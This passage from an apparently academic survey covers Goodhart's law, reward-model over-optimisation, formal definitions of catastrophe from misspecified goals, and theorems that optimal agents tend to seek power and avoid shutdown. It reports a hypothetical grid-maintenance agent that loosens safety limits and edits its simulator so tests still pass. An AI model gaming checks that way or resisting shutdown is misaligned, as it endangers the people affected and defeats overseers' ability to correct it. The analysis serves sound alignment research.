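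If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, the KL penalty works. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected utility then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that utility has no upper bound. To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best one 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence.

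These results are reassuring about two small models from several years ago. Kwa and colleagues measured the reward, not the error, although a light-tailed reward would usually mean a light-tailed error. They also note that there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so the search could easily have missed the ones that matter.

### Over-optimised reward models

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. If reward models' errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, as one might hope from the measurements above, the gold reward should not have fallen.

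Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are not independent. Outputs with large errors may have features that the proxy scores highly but people dislike, so that utility falls as error rises. The researchers also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the models Gao's team used had heavy-tailed errors.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale and varied the amount of preference data. A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The improvement in gold reward was roughly proportional to the square root of either the divergence budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and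 implies that the right amount of optimisation grows very slowly with the data. To raise the ceiling on the improvement by about 41 per cent, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, from 300,000 to 90 billion.

Aouad and colleagues derive the same formula from a model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal. They prove that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor, and that if the comparisons are well chosen, the gain does not collapse no matter how large the divergence budget is. The formula therefore describes where improvement stops but does not explain a decline. The experiment also treats the gold model as the truth, so it measures the harm from having too little data about the gold model but not any harm from the gold model missing part of what people want.

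The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation in several kinds of training and in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. According to research it cites, performance on the true goal inevitably improves and then declines under a broad class of such methods. That can't be true of every proxy, since the expected value of the goal never falls when the goal and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed.

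### Errors that depend on the goal

A critic can object that real misspecification does not resemble an independent error added to the true goal. Anyone can write a measure as the goal plus an error, because the error is defined as the measure minus the goal, but this gives no reason to expect the error to be independent of the goal. For the cleaning robot described earlier, the meter's error is 0 at the dock, 0 in the clean room and 30 in the room with the spill, which is the outcome the owner most wants to avoid.

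*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if a measure's error is independent of the true value, selecting by that measure is never worse on average than picking at random. The simplest model assumes independent error, so it rules out the possibility that worries people most, that hard optimisation does worse than that.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. The additive model with independent error represents only the regressional variant, in which selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. In the extremal variant, high scores come from unusual conditions where the usual relationship between measure and goal breaks down. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal variant, acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by changing them in the register. The adversarial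 variant involves other agents with their own aims. The standard example is a story about colonial India, in which people supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

When the error depends on the goal, light tails no longer guarantee success. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is standard normal, options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The error averages zero at every level of the goal, so the measure is unbiased. But the highest scores come almost entirely from options worth between −1 and 1, because only these can score above their true value. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected goal tends to 0 as the score rises. The limit is actually 1, because the best of the options with errors need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but they are right that the gains no longer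 grow without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The measure's error again averages zero at every level of the goal, and its variance is the same everywhere, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. Strong optimisation therefore selects the options with the heaviest error tails, which are the worst ones, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. A developer who checked the average and variance of the errors at every level would not detect the problem.

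In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) set out to drop the independence assumption, and they solve two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal varies more than the error. Among options that score above a high cut-off m, the expected goal is then about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, a cut-off of 10 gives an expected goal of roughly 8 if the covariance is 0, 7.1 if it is 0.25, and 10 if it is −0.25. Dependence changes how much the expected goal rises with the cut-off, but in this case more optimisation always helps. The paper calls this benign, even though the correlation between goal and measure among top scorers falls to zero.

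In the second case, the goal is exponential with an average of 1, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Optimisation pushes the expected goal towards 0, the lowest value it can take. If the density of the error falls off as x^(−3), the expected goal at a cut-off of 100 is about 0.0001. A lighter tail makes the decline faster, because a large error is then even stronger evidence that the goal is tiny. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the independent models.

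Majka and El-Mhamdi answer the objection only in part. They show that the result depends on how the goal and the error are related, as well as on tail weight. But their two hand-picked relationships are too few for a general theory, and the second practically guarantees the bad outcome by attaching large errors to poor options. They also leave open what happens when the goal is heavy-tailed and depends on the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) takes a similar approach to reward models, treating the reward as a mix of true acceptability and a spurious component. The damage depends on how the spurious component varies with true acceptability. In a two-point example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward seemed predictive beforehand.

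None of these models shows which link real proxies have to the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can find out in advance, because measuring the error would require an exact statement of that goal. It concludes that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default, partly because it holds that safety requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. That condition is too strict, since equal tails are harmless when the error and the goal are independent and normally distributed. Not knowing the tails is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that hard optimisation is usually harmful.

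### Goodhart's law as geometry

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the issue by not using an error term. They work with Markov decision processes and describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The possible policies then form a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions. Every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the angle between the true reward and the proxy measures how much they disagree.

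Suppose a robot has three hours to tidy rooms, which take two hours each, and sort drawers, which take one hour each. The owner cares only about the number of tidied rooms, x, but the proxy also counts sorted drawers, y. The proxy is therefore x + y, which is at 45 degrees to the true reward. The robot starts at zero and improves its proxy score by the steepest route, so at first it does more of both tasks. At one room and one drawer it reaches the time limit, and its path has to turn because it can now raise its score only by giving up rooms for drawers. It ends with three drawers and no rooms. The owner's reward rises from 0 to 1 before the robot reaches the limit, then falls back to 0.

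Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive an early-stopping rule. The developer assumes an upper bound θ on the angle and stops when the proxy gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. With θ = 45 degrees, the threshold for the robot is 1. Its gain is about 1.41 along the first stretch and 0.45 along the second, so it stops at the turn, where the owner is best off. The rule can fail if the bound is too low. With a bound of 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.37, and the robot would continue to the end.

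In 30,400 experiments on small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. Karwowski and colleagues generated the environments and rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that the effect can arise without being designed in. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any reward function within the assumed angle would start to decline. Applying it to a large system would also require estimates of how often the system takes each action in each state, which can be hard to obtain and noisy.

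### What "catastrophic" means here

Kwa and colleagues call a result catastrophic when optimisation leaves people no better off than they would be without it, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses the word in the same way. In the table of scores, the catastrophic limit is 0, the value of an average option. The power-law case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang class as strong also ends at the average, after the measure has done some good for a while. Among the additive models, only those in which the error depends on the goal end up below the starting point, and in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example the worst possible option is worthless rather than harmful. A catastrophe in Kwa and colleagues' sense would waste the money a developer spent on training and leave users with a model about as useful as the one it started from.

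## When does a misspecified goal lead to catastrophe and not just a poor result?

Optimisation can leave people much worse off than before only if it takes away something they already had. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a model in which this can happen, and several later attempts to define catastrophe formally build on it or respond to it. In their model, an agent optimises a proxy that leaves out some of the things people care about but contains no random error. Because resources are limited, the agent can increase what the proxy measures by taking resources from what it leaves out.

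### A goal that leaves something out

In this model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value, such as happiness or beauty. Every feature has a lowest possible value. Increasing any feature uses more resources, and a fixed supply of resources limits which states are feasible. True utility rises with every feature, while the proxy depends on only some features and rises with each of those. Resource use, true utility and the proxy all change continuously with the features. The agent moves through feasible states, by any route, towards one with the highest possible proxy score.

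Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every feature the proxy ignores ends up at its lowest possible value. Neth reproduces the short proof. Suppose an agent has reached the highest proxy score its resources allow, but an ignored feature is still above its minimum. The agent could lower that feature slightly without changing the score, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. That would raise the score, so it wasn't the highest possible. As with the extra stone in Hex, the argument establishes a property of the best state without finding it, so the theorem doesn't require a solved environment.

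The result may seem too obvious to need a proof. Stuart Russell had already remarked in an online discussion that a system that optimises only some variables will often set the others to extreme values, and that people may dislike the outcome if they care about one of those others. The theorem mainly adds exact conditions. The model is more useful for explaining when an extreme value leads to disaster, because that requires a further assumption.

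Suppose a council has 100 units of money to split between roads and clean water, and an agent manages the budget using a proxy that counts only roads. By the theorem, all the money goes to roads. The table shows the effect on true utility when it is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, and when it is the sum of their natural logarithms.

| Roads | Water | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
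|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | No lower limit |

Both utility functions treat roads and water alike, and under both, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. With square roots, the agent reduces the council's utility by 29 per cent, which is a poor result. With logarithms, utility falls without bound as the water runs out. (Zero has no logarithm, so strictly speaking the minimum amount of water must be slightly above zero.) The proxy, the budget and the agent's behaviour are the same in both cases, so the result is catastrophic only because the logarithmic function assumes that no quantity of roads can make up for a complete lack of water.

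A claim that some loss is infinitely bad is a claim about which gambles people would refuse. The sum of the logarithms of the two amounts falls without bound as either amount approaches 0, while their product falls only to 0. Both functions rank every split in the same order, so they describe the same preferences when outcomes are certain, but not when there is risk. A council that goes by the logarithms would reject any plan with the slightest chance of leaving no water at all, however good the roads, whereas one that goes by the product would accept a small enough chance.

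### How low can things go?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general condition for unlimited harm. It concerns the set of states that the budget allows and that have at least a given level of utility, ignoring any lower limits on the features. For every level of utility, this set must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In practice, if one feature keeps falling, utility must eventually drop below the chosen level, however much the budget allows other features to rise. The condition holds exactly when optimizing every proxy that omits a feature can push true utility down to any level, however low, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

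Neth objects that the condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. The proviso at the end makes it too weak. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget requires that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20. The compactness condition holds. If both features start at 3, the agent reduces utility from 6 to about 4.25. But if both start at 2, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, because y cannot fall below zero and the agent uses budget that people had left unused.

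The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If no state is worth less than some level, then the states worth at least that level are all the states within the budget, and these stretch to infinity because people can always lower a feature further. But an outcome can surely be terrible even if there is a limit to how bad outcomes can get.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they are today. The council's even split meets this condition, since its utility of 14.1 is higher than any the council can achieve without water. But suppose instead that the council starts by spending 36 units on roads and 4 on water,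 and wastes the other 60. Its utility is 8, and the agent raises it to 10. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, still holds. It requires only that the best feasible states keep some omitted feature above its minimum, so the agent misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present.

Both conditions depend only on how people rank states, so they give the same answer for logarithms and for the product. That helps if one doubts that value has a natural scale, but a ranking cannot show whether a loss is large. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem shows that an ignored feature ends at its minimum, and the condition assumes that every such state is worse than today's. Still, critics have a specific claim to dispute, that the proxy ignores something so important that nothing else could compensate for its loss. Breathable air is an obvious candidate, since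 few reward functions include it.

The proof also works only if lowering an ignored feature frees resources for something the proxy counts, an assumption that critics have given too little attention. If the council's water comes from a clean spring that takes no resources to maintain, the agent gains nothing by spoiling it. Defenders of the extinction argument answer that a sufficiently powerful agent could use almost anything as raw material, but the model assumes this rather than deriving it. The model represents scarcity, plural values and gaps in measurement, but leaves out other agents, natural disasters and any delay between an action and its effects. Neth points out that such outside influences might stop an agent from driving a feature to its minimum.

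### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. One is to have the agent keep every feature the proxy omits at its present level. Any improvement in the proxy then also improves true utility, because nothing else gets worse. For the council with 36 units of roads and 4 of water, the agent would raise roads to 96 and keep water at 4, for a utility of 11.8.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each moment, people work out how much true utility an extra unit of spending on each feature would add. They then give the agent a proxy that covers only the features where spending adds the most and the least, while the others stay fixed. If each feature adds its square root to utility, utility rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit for a feature that has 1 unit but only 0.05 for a feature that has 100, so moving money from the second to the first raises utility. Zhuang and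 Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of process converges to the best feasible state if their compactness condition holds.

Neth replies that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything they value. They would have to measure true utility to find out where spending does the most good, and monitor the ignored features to hold them constant. Neth considers a more modest policy of optimising a proxy until things visibly get worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This needs only a rough sense of whether life is improving. But the harm may appear late, and people may not be able to tell whether the proxy or some unrelated event caused it.

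### How much would a designer have to communicate?

Omitting a feature is only one way to misspecify a goal. Marklund and colleagues' theorem on the information a safe proxy needs covers a much wider range of faulty objectives, as long as they score outcomes. It does not cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do.

Their model has a list of possible outcomes and a list of policies, both possibly infinite. The designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1, and the designer must choose the proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then knows exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

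Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The contemporary value is the best average performance of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best average performance of a fully capable agent that maximises a reward function containing no information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse, since such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two values.

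The theorem states that a proxy with safe average performance must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of primordial performance.

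A simplified version of their proof shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and that one outcome in a hundred is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, but the agent will, and it will choose the outcome in that group that scores highest on the proxy. If the proxy carries no information, the chosen outcome is safe one time in a hundred. To raise this to half the time, the designer must convey an average of at least 2.3 bits about each group, even though the agent will use only one. Because the groups are independent, information about one doesn't help with another, so the total comes to about 2,300 bits.

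This proof relies on how the proxy ranks outcomes and on the chance that each is attainable, so it doesn't require solving the environment to find the agent's best policy. It does assume that the agent finds that policy, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, as mentioned earlier, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which ones are good.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem with an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could forbid either trick once it knew about it, but there are too many possible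 tricks to list in advance. An outcome here is a full record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take up terabytes. Since any particular record is unlikely to be attainable, a contingency plan might need to include millions or billions of records.

That calculation is less convincing than the theorem. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of an outcome's description. If one outcome in a million is safe, any particular outcome is attainable with a chance of one in a billion, and the designer again wants safety half the time, the simplified formula gives about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Collecting that much from human comparisons would be very hard, because each comparison supplies at most one bit. But the formula includes information from any source, and a large collection of books and websites holds far more than a gigabyte, much of it about what people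 want. For D alone to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in a number with more than four trillion zeros. They may be that rare among raw records, nearly all of which are gibberish. But a designer can exclude gibberish with a one-sentence rule, a shortcut that the assumption of independent rewards rules out.

In the version of the theorem for groups of outcomes with equal rewards, p is the chance of attaining some outcome in a given group, so the size of the requirement depends on the groups. Marklund and colleagues observe that it stays just as large if the outcomes in a group are always attainable or unattainable together. But if the groups are so broad that an agent can reach any given group half the time, the 2,300 bits in the simplified example shrink to fewer than 5. The force of the theorem therefore depends on how well a system can generalise from some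 outcomes to others, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can convey, some proxy within that limit improves on the contemporary value if the agent optimises it gently enough. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding random noise to a faint copy of the true reward. The noise favours neither better nor worse policies, so at the start of optimisation the truly better ones gain slightly more probability on average. The result requires finite lists of outcomes and policies, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. The law does not specify how gentle the optimisation must be, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny.

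The model captures how hard it is to describe values and the danger of an agent that knows far more about the world than its designer did when writing the objective. It leaves out people who could notice a problem and correct the objective. Marklund and colleagues expect that continual correction would reduce the burden on the designer. They leave open whether the result applies to systems that stop learning before deployment and no longer explicitly maximise anything.

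### Goals that pass a test

In the model by Cross and colleagues, developers don't have to accept the first proxy that training produces. They deploy an agent only if its values agree closely enough with their own. A proxy is catastrophic in this model if optimising it without limit drives human value down to its level in the worst possible state. To count as catastrophic, a proxy must have this effect for every set of starting probabilities and every kind of optimiser, not just the Boltzmann optimiser described earlier.

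Suppose first that there are finitely many states, that values run from 0 to 1, and that people consider no state perfect. Cross and colleagues prove that a test rules out all catastrophic proxies only if it allows no disagreement between the proxy and people's values. They take the true values and change the worst state's value to 1. The resulting proxy differs from the true values in only one state, but the agent now prefers that state to all others. For a railway with ten switches, which has 1,024 settings, a proxy can therefore be catastrophic even if it is wrong about only one setting.

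If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also downgrade every one of them, so developers can make more errors before a proxy becomes catastrophic. In the railway example from the opening section, people value letting both trains go straight at 0.9. If they valued it at 1, a catastrophic proxy would have to disagree with them about at least two of the four settings instead of one. But a proxy with fewer errors can still be dangerous. An agent that valued both the ideal setting and the crash at 1 would disagree with people about only one setting, and it might crash the trains half the time. Its proxy wouldn't count as catastrophic because some optimisers would happen to choose the ideal setting.

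The result is worse for continuous worlds. Cross and colleagues allow the agent's values to differ from people's by a small tolerance everywhere, and by more than that only with a small probability. Some catastrophic proxy passes no matter how small both allowances are or how the developers distribute their test samples over the states. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the proxy at the worst state.

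A worked example shows how such a spike could stay hidden. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, which is also its value to people. The proxy equals 95 per cent of the true value, except in a strip one billionth wide next to 0, where it climbs to 1 at 0, the worst state. A test on a million random states would miss the strip 99.9 per cent of the time. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all states equally likely, the expected value to people is above 0.99 at an optimising power of k = 300 and below 0.02 at k = 500. Making the strip a thousand times narrower only moves the collapse from k of about 415 to about 554. A much stricter test therefore adds little safety against a proxy of this kind, and people would see steady improvement until shortly before the collapse.

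Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a spike is not very natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strong. Their model has no distribution over proxies, so they would have to add one to estimate the probability of catastrophe. One candidate would favour simple proxies, since machine-learning systems tend to learn simple functions. But how simple a proxy is depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make any given proxy as likely or unlikely as one wishes. A useful estimate would need to establish in which language the simple proxies are the ones a training process tends to produce.

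Their third version returns to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's lists of features, but now the proxy includes every feature and differs from true utility only in how it trades them off. If the feasible states are bounded, such a proxy can push true utility down to a given level if and only if some efficient state has true utility at or below that level. A state is efficient if no feature can improve without another getting worse. For the council, every split that uses the whole budget is efficient, and with square-root utility the worst of these is the split with no water, which has a true utility of 10. Maximizing a proxy that adds up the money, but counts each unit of water as 0.99 units of roads, leads to that split. Including a feature in the proxy therefore doesn't protect it if the proxy gets its diminishing returns wrong. But any proxy that increases with both roads and water avoids the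 worst state, in which the council has neither.

These theorems don't require a solved environment either, because the model has no actions or obstacles, search takes no effort, and an optimiser by definition finds the states it values most. The model includes imperfect testing and growing power, but it assumes away the questions of whether a real agent could find a one-in-a-billion spike and whether people would stop it first.

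### Measuring the drop

Defining catastrophe as the worst possible state is too narrow, because that is the state a malicious agent would aim for. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that the usual worry about misaligned AI is indifference. People who cut down a rainforest do not set out to hurt the animals in it, and the animals would fare even worse if they did. It is too broad to count any shortfall from the best possible agent as a catastrophe, since an imperfect agent can still do a great deal of good.

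They propose two other reference points, baseline value and orthogonal value. Baseline value is the total reward that people can expect if nobody deploys the agent, with later rewards discounted. Any outcome below it is harmful, but that includes a robot knocking over a vase, so the definition needs a scale. Orthogonal value, the other end of the scale, is the expected reward of a sequence of states that is unrelated to human preferences and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The degree of catastrophe is the share of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value that the agent causes, so 0 means no harm and 1 means that the agent has undone all the benefits of human activity and other favourable conditions.

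Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 board that wraps around at the edges. People like being near one square and dislike being near another. They have already moved close to the good square and tend to keep approaching it. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position chosen without regard to their wishes is as likely to be near the bad square as near the good one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present position and 3.7 from expected progress. An agent that froze everything in place would score 4.1, which makes it 47 per cent catastrophic. It is debatable whether permanent stagnation should be called catastrophic, but the definition treats lost progress and destroyed achievements alike.

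A bad position on this board would not be a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues turn to Minecraft. Their version of the game has a billion cells and 440 types of block, and a designer wants an agent to help finish a city. A program of 12 symbols can describe a completely random arrangement of blocks, and another short program can describe a world of only air, but neither world contains a city. Programs this short seem very unlikely to describe any city, including the city of giant spiders that the designer would hate most. Orthogonal value therefore corresponds to losing everything people have built, which is still better than the worst case. This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the designer's ideal city has the shortest description, though Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological.

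In a small model, the choice of simplest distribution can change whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe. The table shows the results under several definitions when the agent shifts the council's spending from an even split to roads alone, using square roots for utility.

| Definition | Verdict on the fall from 14.1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: utility ends at or below a chosen level | Met for any level of 10 or more |
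| Neth: worse than the status quo | Met, with a loss of 4.1 |
| Cross and colleagues: as bad as the worst state | Not met, since the worst state is worth 0 |
| Marklund and colleagues: share of the drop to orthogonal value | 29 per cent or more than 100 per cent |

The last row has two answers because a short program could describe either the state with no roads and no water, worth 0, or a random choice among all the states within the budget, worth 10.7 on average. In the second case, the agent does worse than chance. The ambiguity matters less in Minecraft or the real world, where an empty world and a random one are both disasters.

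The definition also measures average performance, which can hide a risk of ruin. Suppose baseline value is 10 and orthogonal value is 0. An agent that delivers 20 with 90% probability and 0 with 10% probability averages 18, so its performance is not catastrophic to any degree under this definition, despite the 10% chance of ruin. Ruling out such gambles also requires a limit on the probability of ruin.

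The paper defines catastrophe but proves no theorem about when misaligned agents cause it. Its reference points, baseline value and orthogonal value, are more practical than the best and worst cases because they don't require working out optimal policies. Baseline value requires only a forecast of what people would do without the agent. Orthogonal value requires no forecast of anyone's behaviour, but it does require finding the shortest program, which may be impossible in general. The model behind the definition includes past human effort, continuing progress and uncertainty about values, but not how an agent acquires its goals or what it would do with them.

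In an early version of their paper on the information a proxy needs, Marklund and colleagues defined the lower end of the scale as the result of a highly capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal, much like the primordial value. They now consider this definition problematic because it is valid only if such an agent really would do great damage. The theorem about information holds without that assumption, but calling the result a catastrophe requires it. A definition cannot establish how a capable agent would behave if its goal had nothing to do with people.

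## Do most goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown?

The danger from a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would depend partly on whether people could switch it off. Researchers who accept instrumental convergence expect such an agent to resist shutdown. Others, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspect that this expectation comes from imagining machines with human instincts. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) addresses part of this dispute with theorems about what optimal policies usually look like in a fixed environment across possible reward functions. The results depend on the layout of the environment and do not require the agent to have a survival instinct.

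### Six ways to reward a robot

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. It can press its own off switch, or go through a doorway into a room and stay either by the window or at the desk. Each of these three end states is permanent. We give them the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the robot collects the reward of its current state at every step. If it hardly discounts the future, the rewards in the corridor and the doorway barely affect its total, because it spends at most one step in each. The optimal policy is then to go to the end state worth 3.

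| Off | Window | Desk | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Window |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Window |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Desk |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Desk |

The robot goes into the room under four of the six assignments, simply because the room has two places where the highest reward can fall. It also stays away from the desk under four of the six, so avoiding the off state is no more common than avoiding the desk.

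The proof for larger environments uses the same idea. If an assignment makes switching off strictly best, swapping the rewards of the off state and the window makes the window strictly best. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so at least as many assignments favour the room as favour switching off.

### Visits, power and copies

To state this generally, Turner and colleagues describe a policy much as Karwowski and colleagues do, but using only its visits to states. The discounted visit distribution is Σ γ^t e(s_t), averaged if chance plays a part. The discount factor is γ, the state at step t is s_t, and e(s_t) is a list with a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the corridor and switches itself off makes 1 discounted visit to the corridor and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 to the off state. A policy's value is the sum of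 its discounted visits to each state times that state's reward. The agent's options at a state s are therefore the set F(s) of all the visit distributions it can produce from there.

Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s under a reward function R, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The doorway has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards, and the corridor's power approaches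 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

These figures depend on the distribution. If only the off state could carry a reward, it would have the most power. So Turner and colleagues also compare states by counting. In their terms, F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some states in pairs can turn every visit distribution available from s′ into one available from s. In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms with two states each. In both rooms it can stay in the lower state or move to the upper one. In the right-hand room it can also stay in the upper state, but in the left-hand room it has to go back down. Once the left-hand states take the names of the right-hand ones, the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left, and it has one more option there.

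The word "most" also has an exact meaning. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. A statement such as "s has at least as much power as s′" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many entries favour s as favour s′, not counting ties. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because an even split is enough, but it has to hold whichever reward function one starts from. If people are unsure of the reward function, the same definition applies to rearrangements of their probability distribution over reward functions.

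Turner and colleagues prove that if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions, at any discount factor. If two actions also lead into parts of the environment that the agent can't otherwise reach, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. Few environments have such exact symmetry. The robot's corridor lacks it because the robot reaches the off state one step sooner than the window. With a discount factor of 0.5, and rewards of 10, 9, 7 and 0 assigned to the off state, doorway, window and desk, switching off is optimal in 14 of the 24 possible arrangements.

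A further theorem avoids this difficulty by considering only where the agent spends its time in the long run. It implies that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward will not stay in any one given state for ever. A cleaning robot can pause at one spot and then move on, but it cannot move on from being shut down, so it tends to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost is waiting on the left, going left ends the game at once, while going right leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. For most reward functions the agent should go right, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

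The claim that optimal agents seek power is not true by definition. Suppose a robot can go straight to the doorway, or go first to a lounge, where it can either stay for good or continue to the doorway. With uniform rewards and almost no discounting, the lounge has a power of 3/4 and the doorway 2/3. The direct route is still better two times in three, because going to the lounge is better only if the lounge is the best place to stay. Turner and colleagues prove the general point with an example that has the same figures.

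### Agents that are not optimal

A definition of power that assumes optimal play can give the wrong answer. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where for any given person there is a policy that buys the winning ticket, but nobody would say that this person has the power to win. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption and considers any procedure that takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice, perhaps at random. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes A to another set B if some rearrangement turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then each orbit has at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. For the robot, n is 2, because the off state can swap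 rewards with either the window or the desk.

The result does not depend on the robot choosing well. A robot that always chose the end state with the lowest reward would also enter the room in four of the six cases. With k = 1, the Boltzmann optimiser described earlier is also more likely to enter the room than to switch itself off in four of the six. It switches itself off with a probability of about 67 per cent if that is worth 3, 24 per cent if it is worth 2, and 9 per cent if it is worth 1. A robot that presses the off switch whatever the rewards is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

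The result is harder to interpret because it applies so widely. A robot that picks one of the three end states at random will avoid the off state two times in three, even though it is not trying to survive. The theorem covers this robot too, so it can't depend on an agent working out that survival is useful. It shows that choices tend to land on the side with more outcomes.

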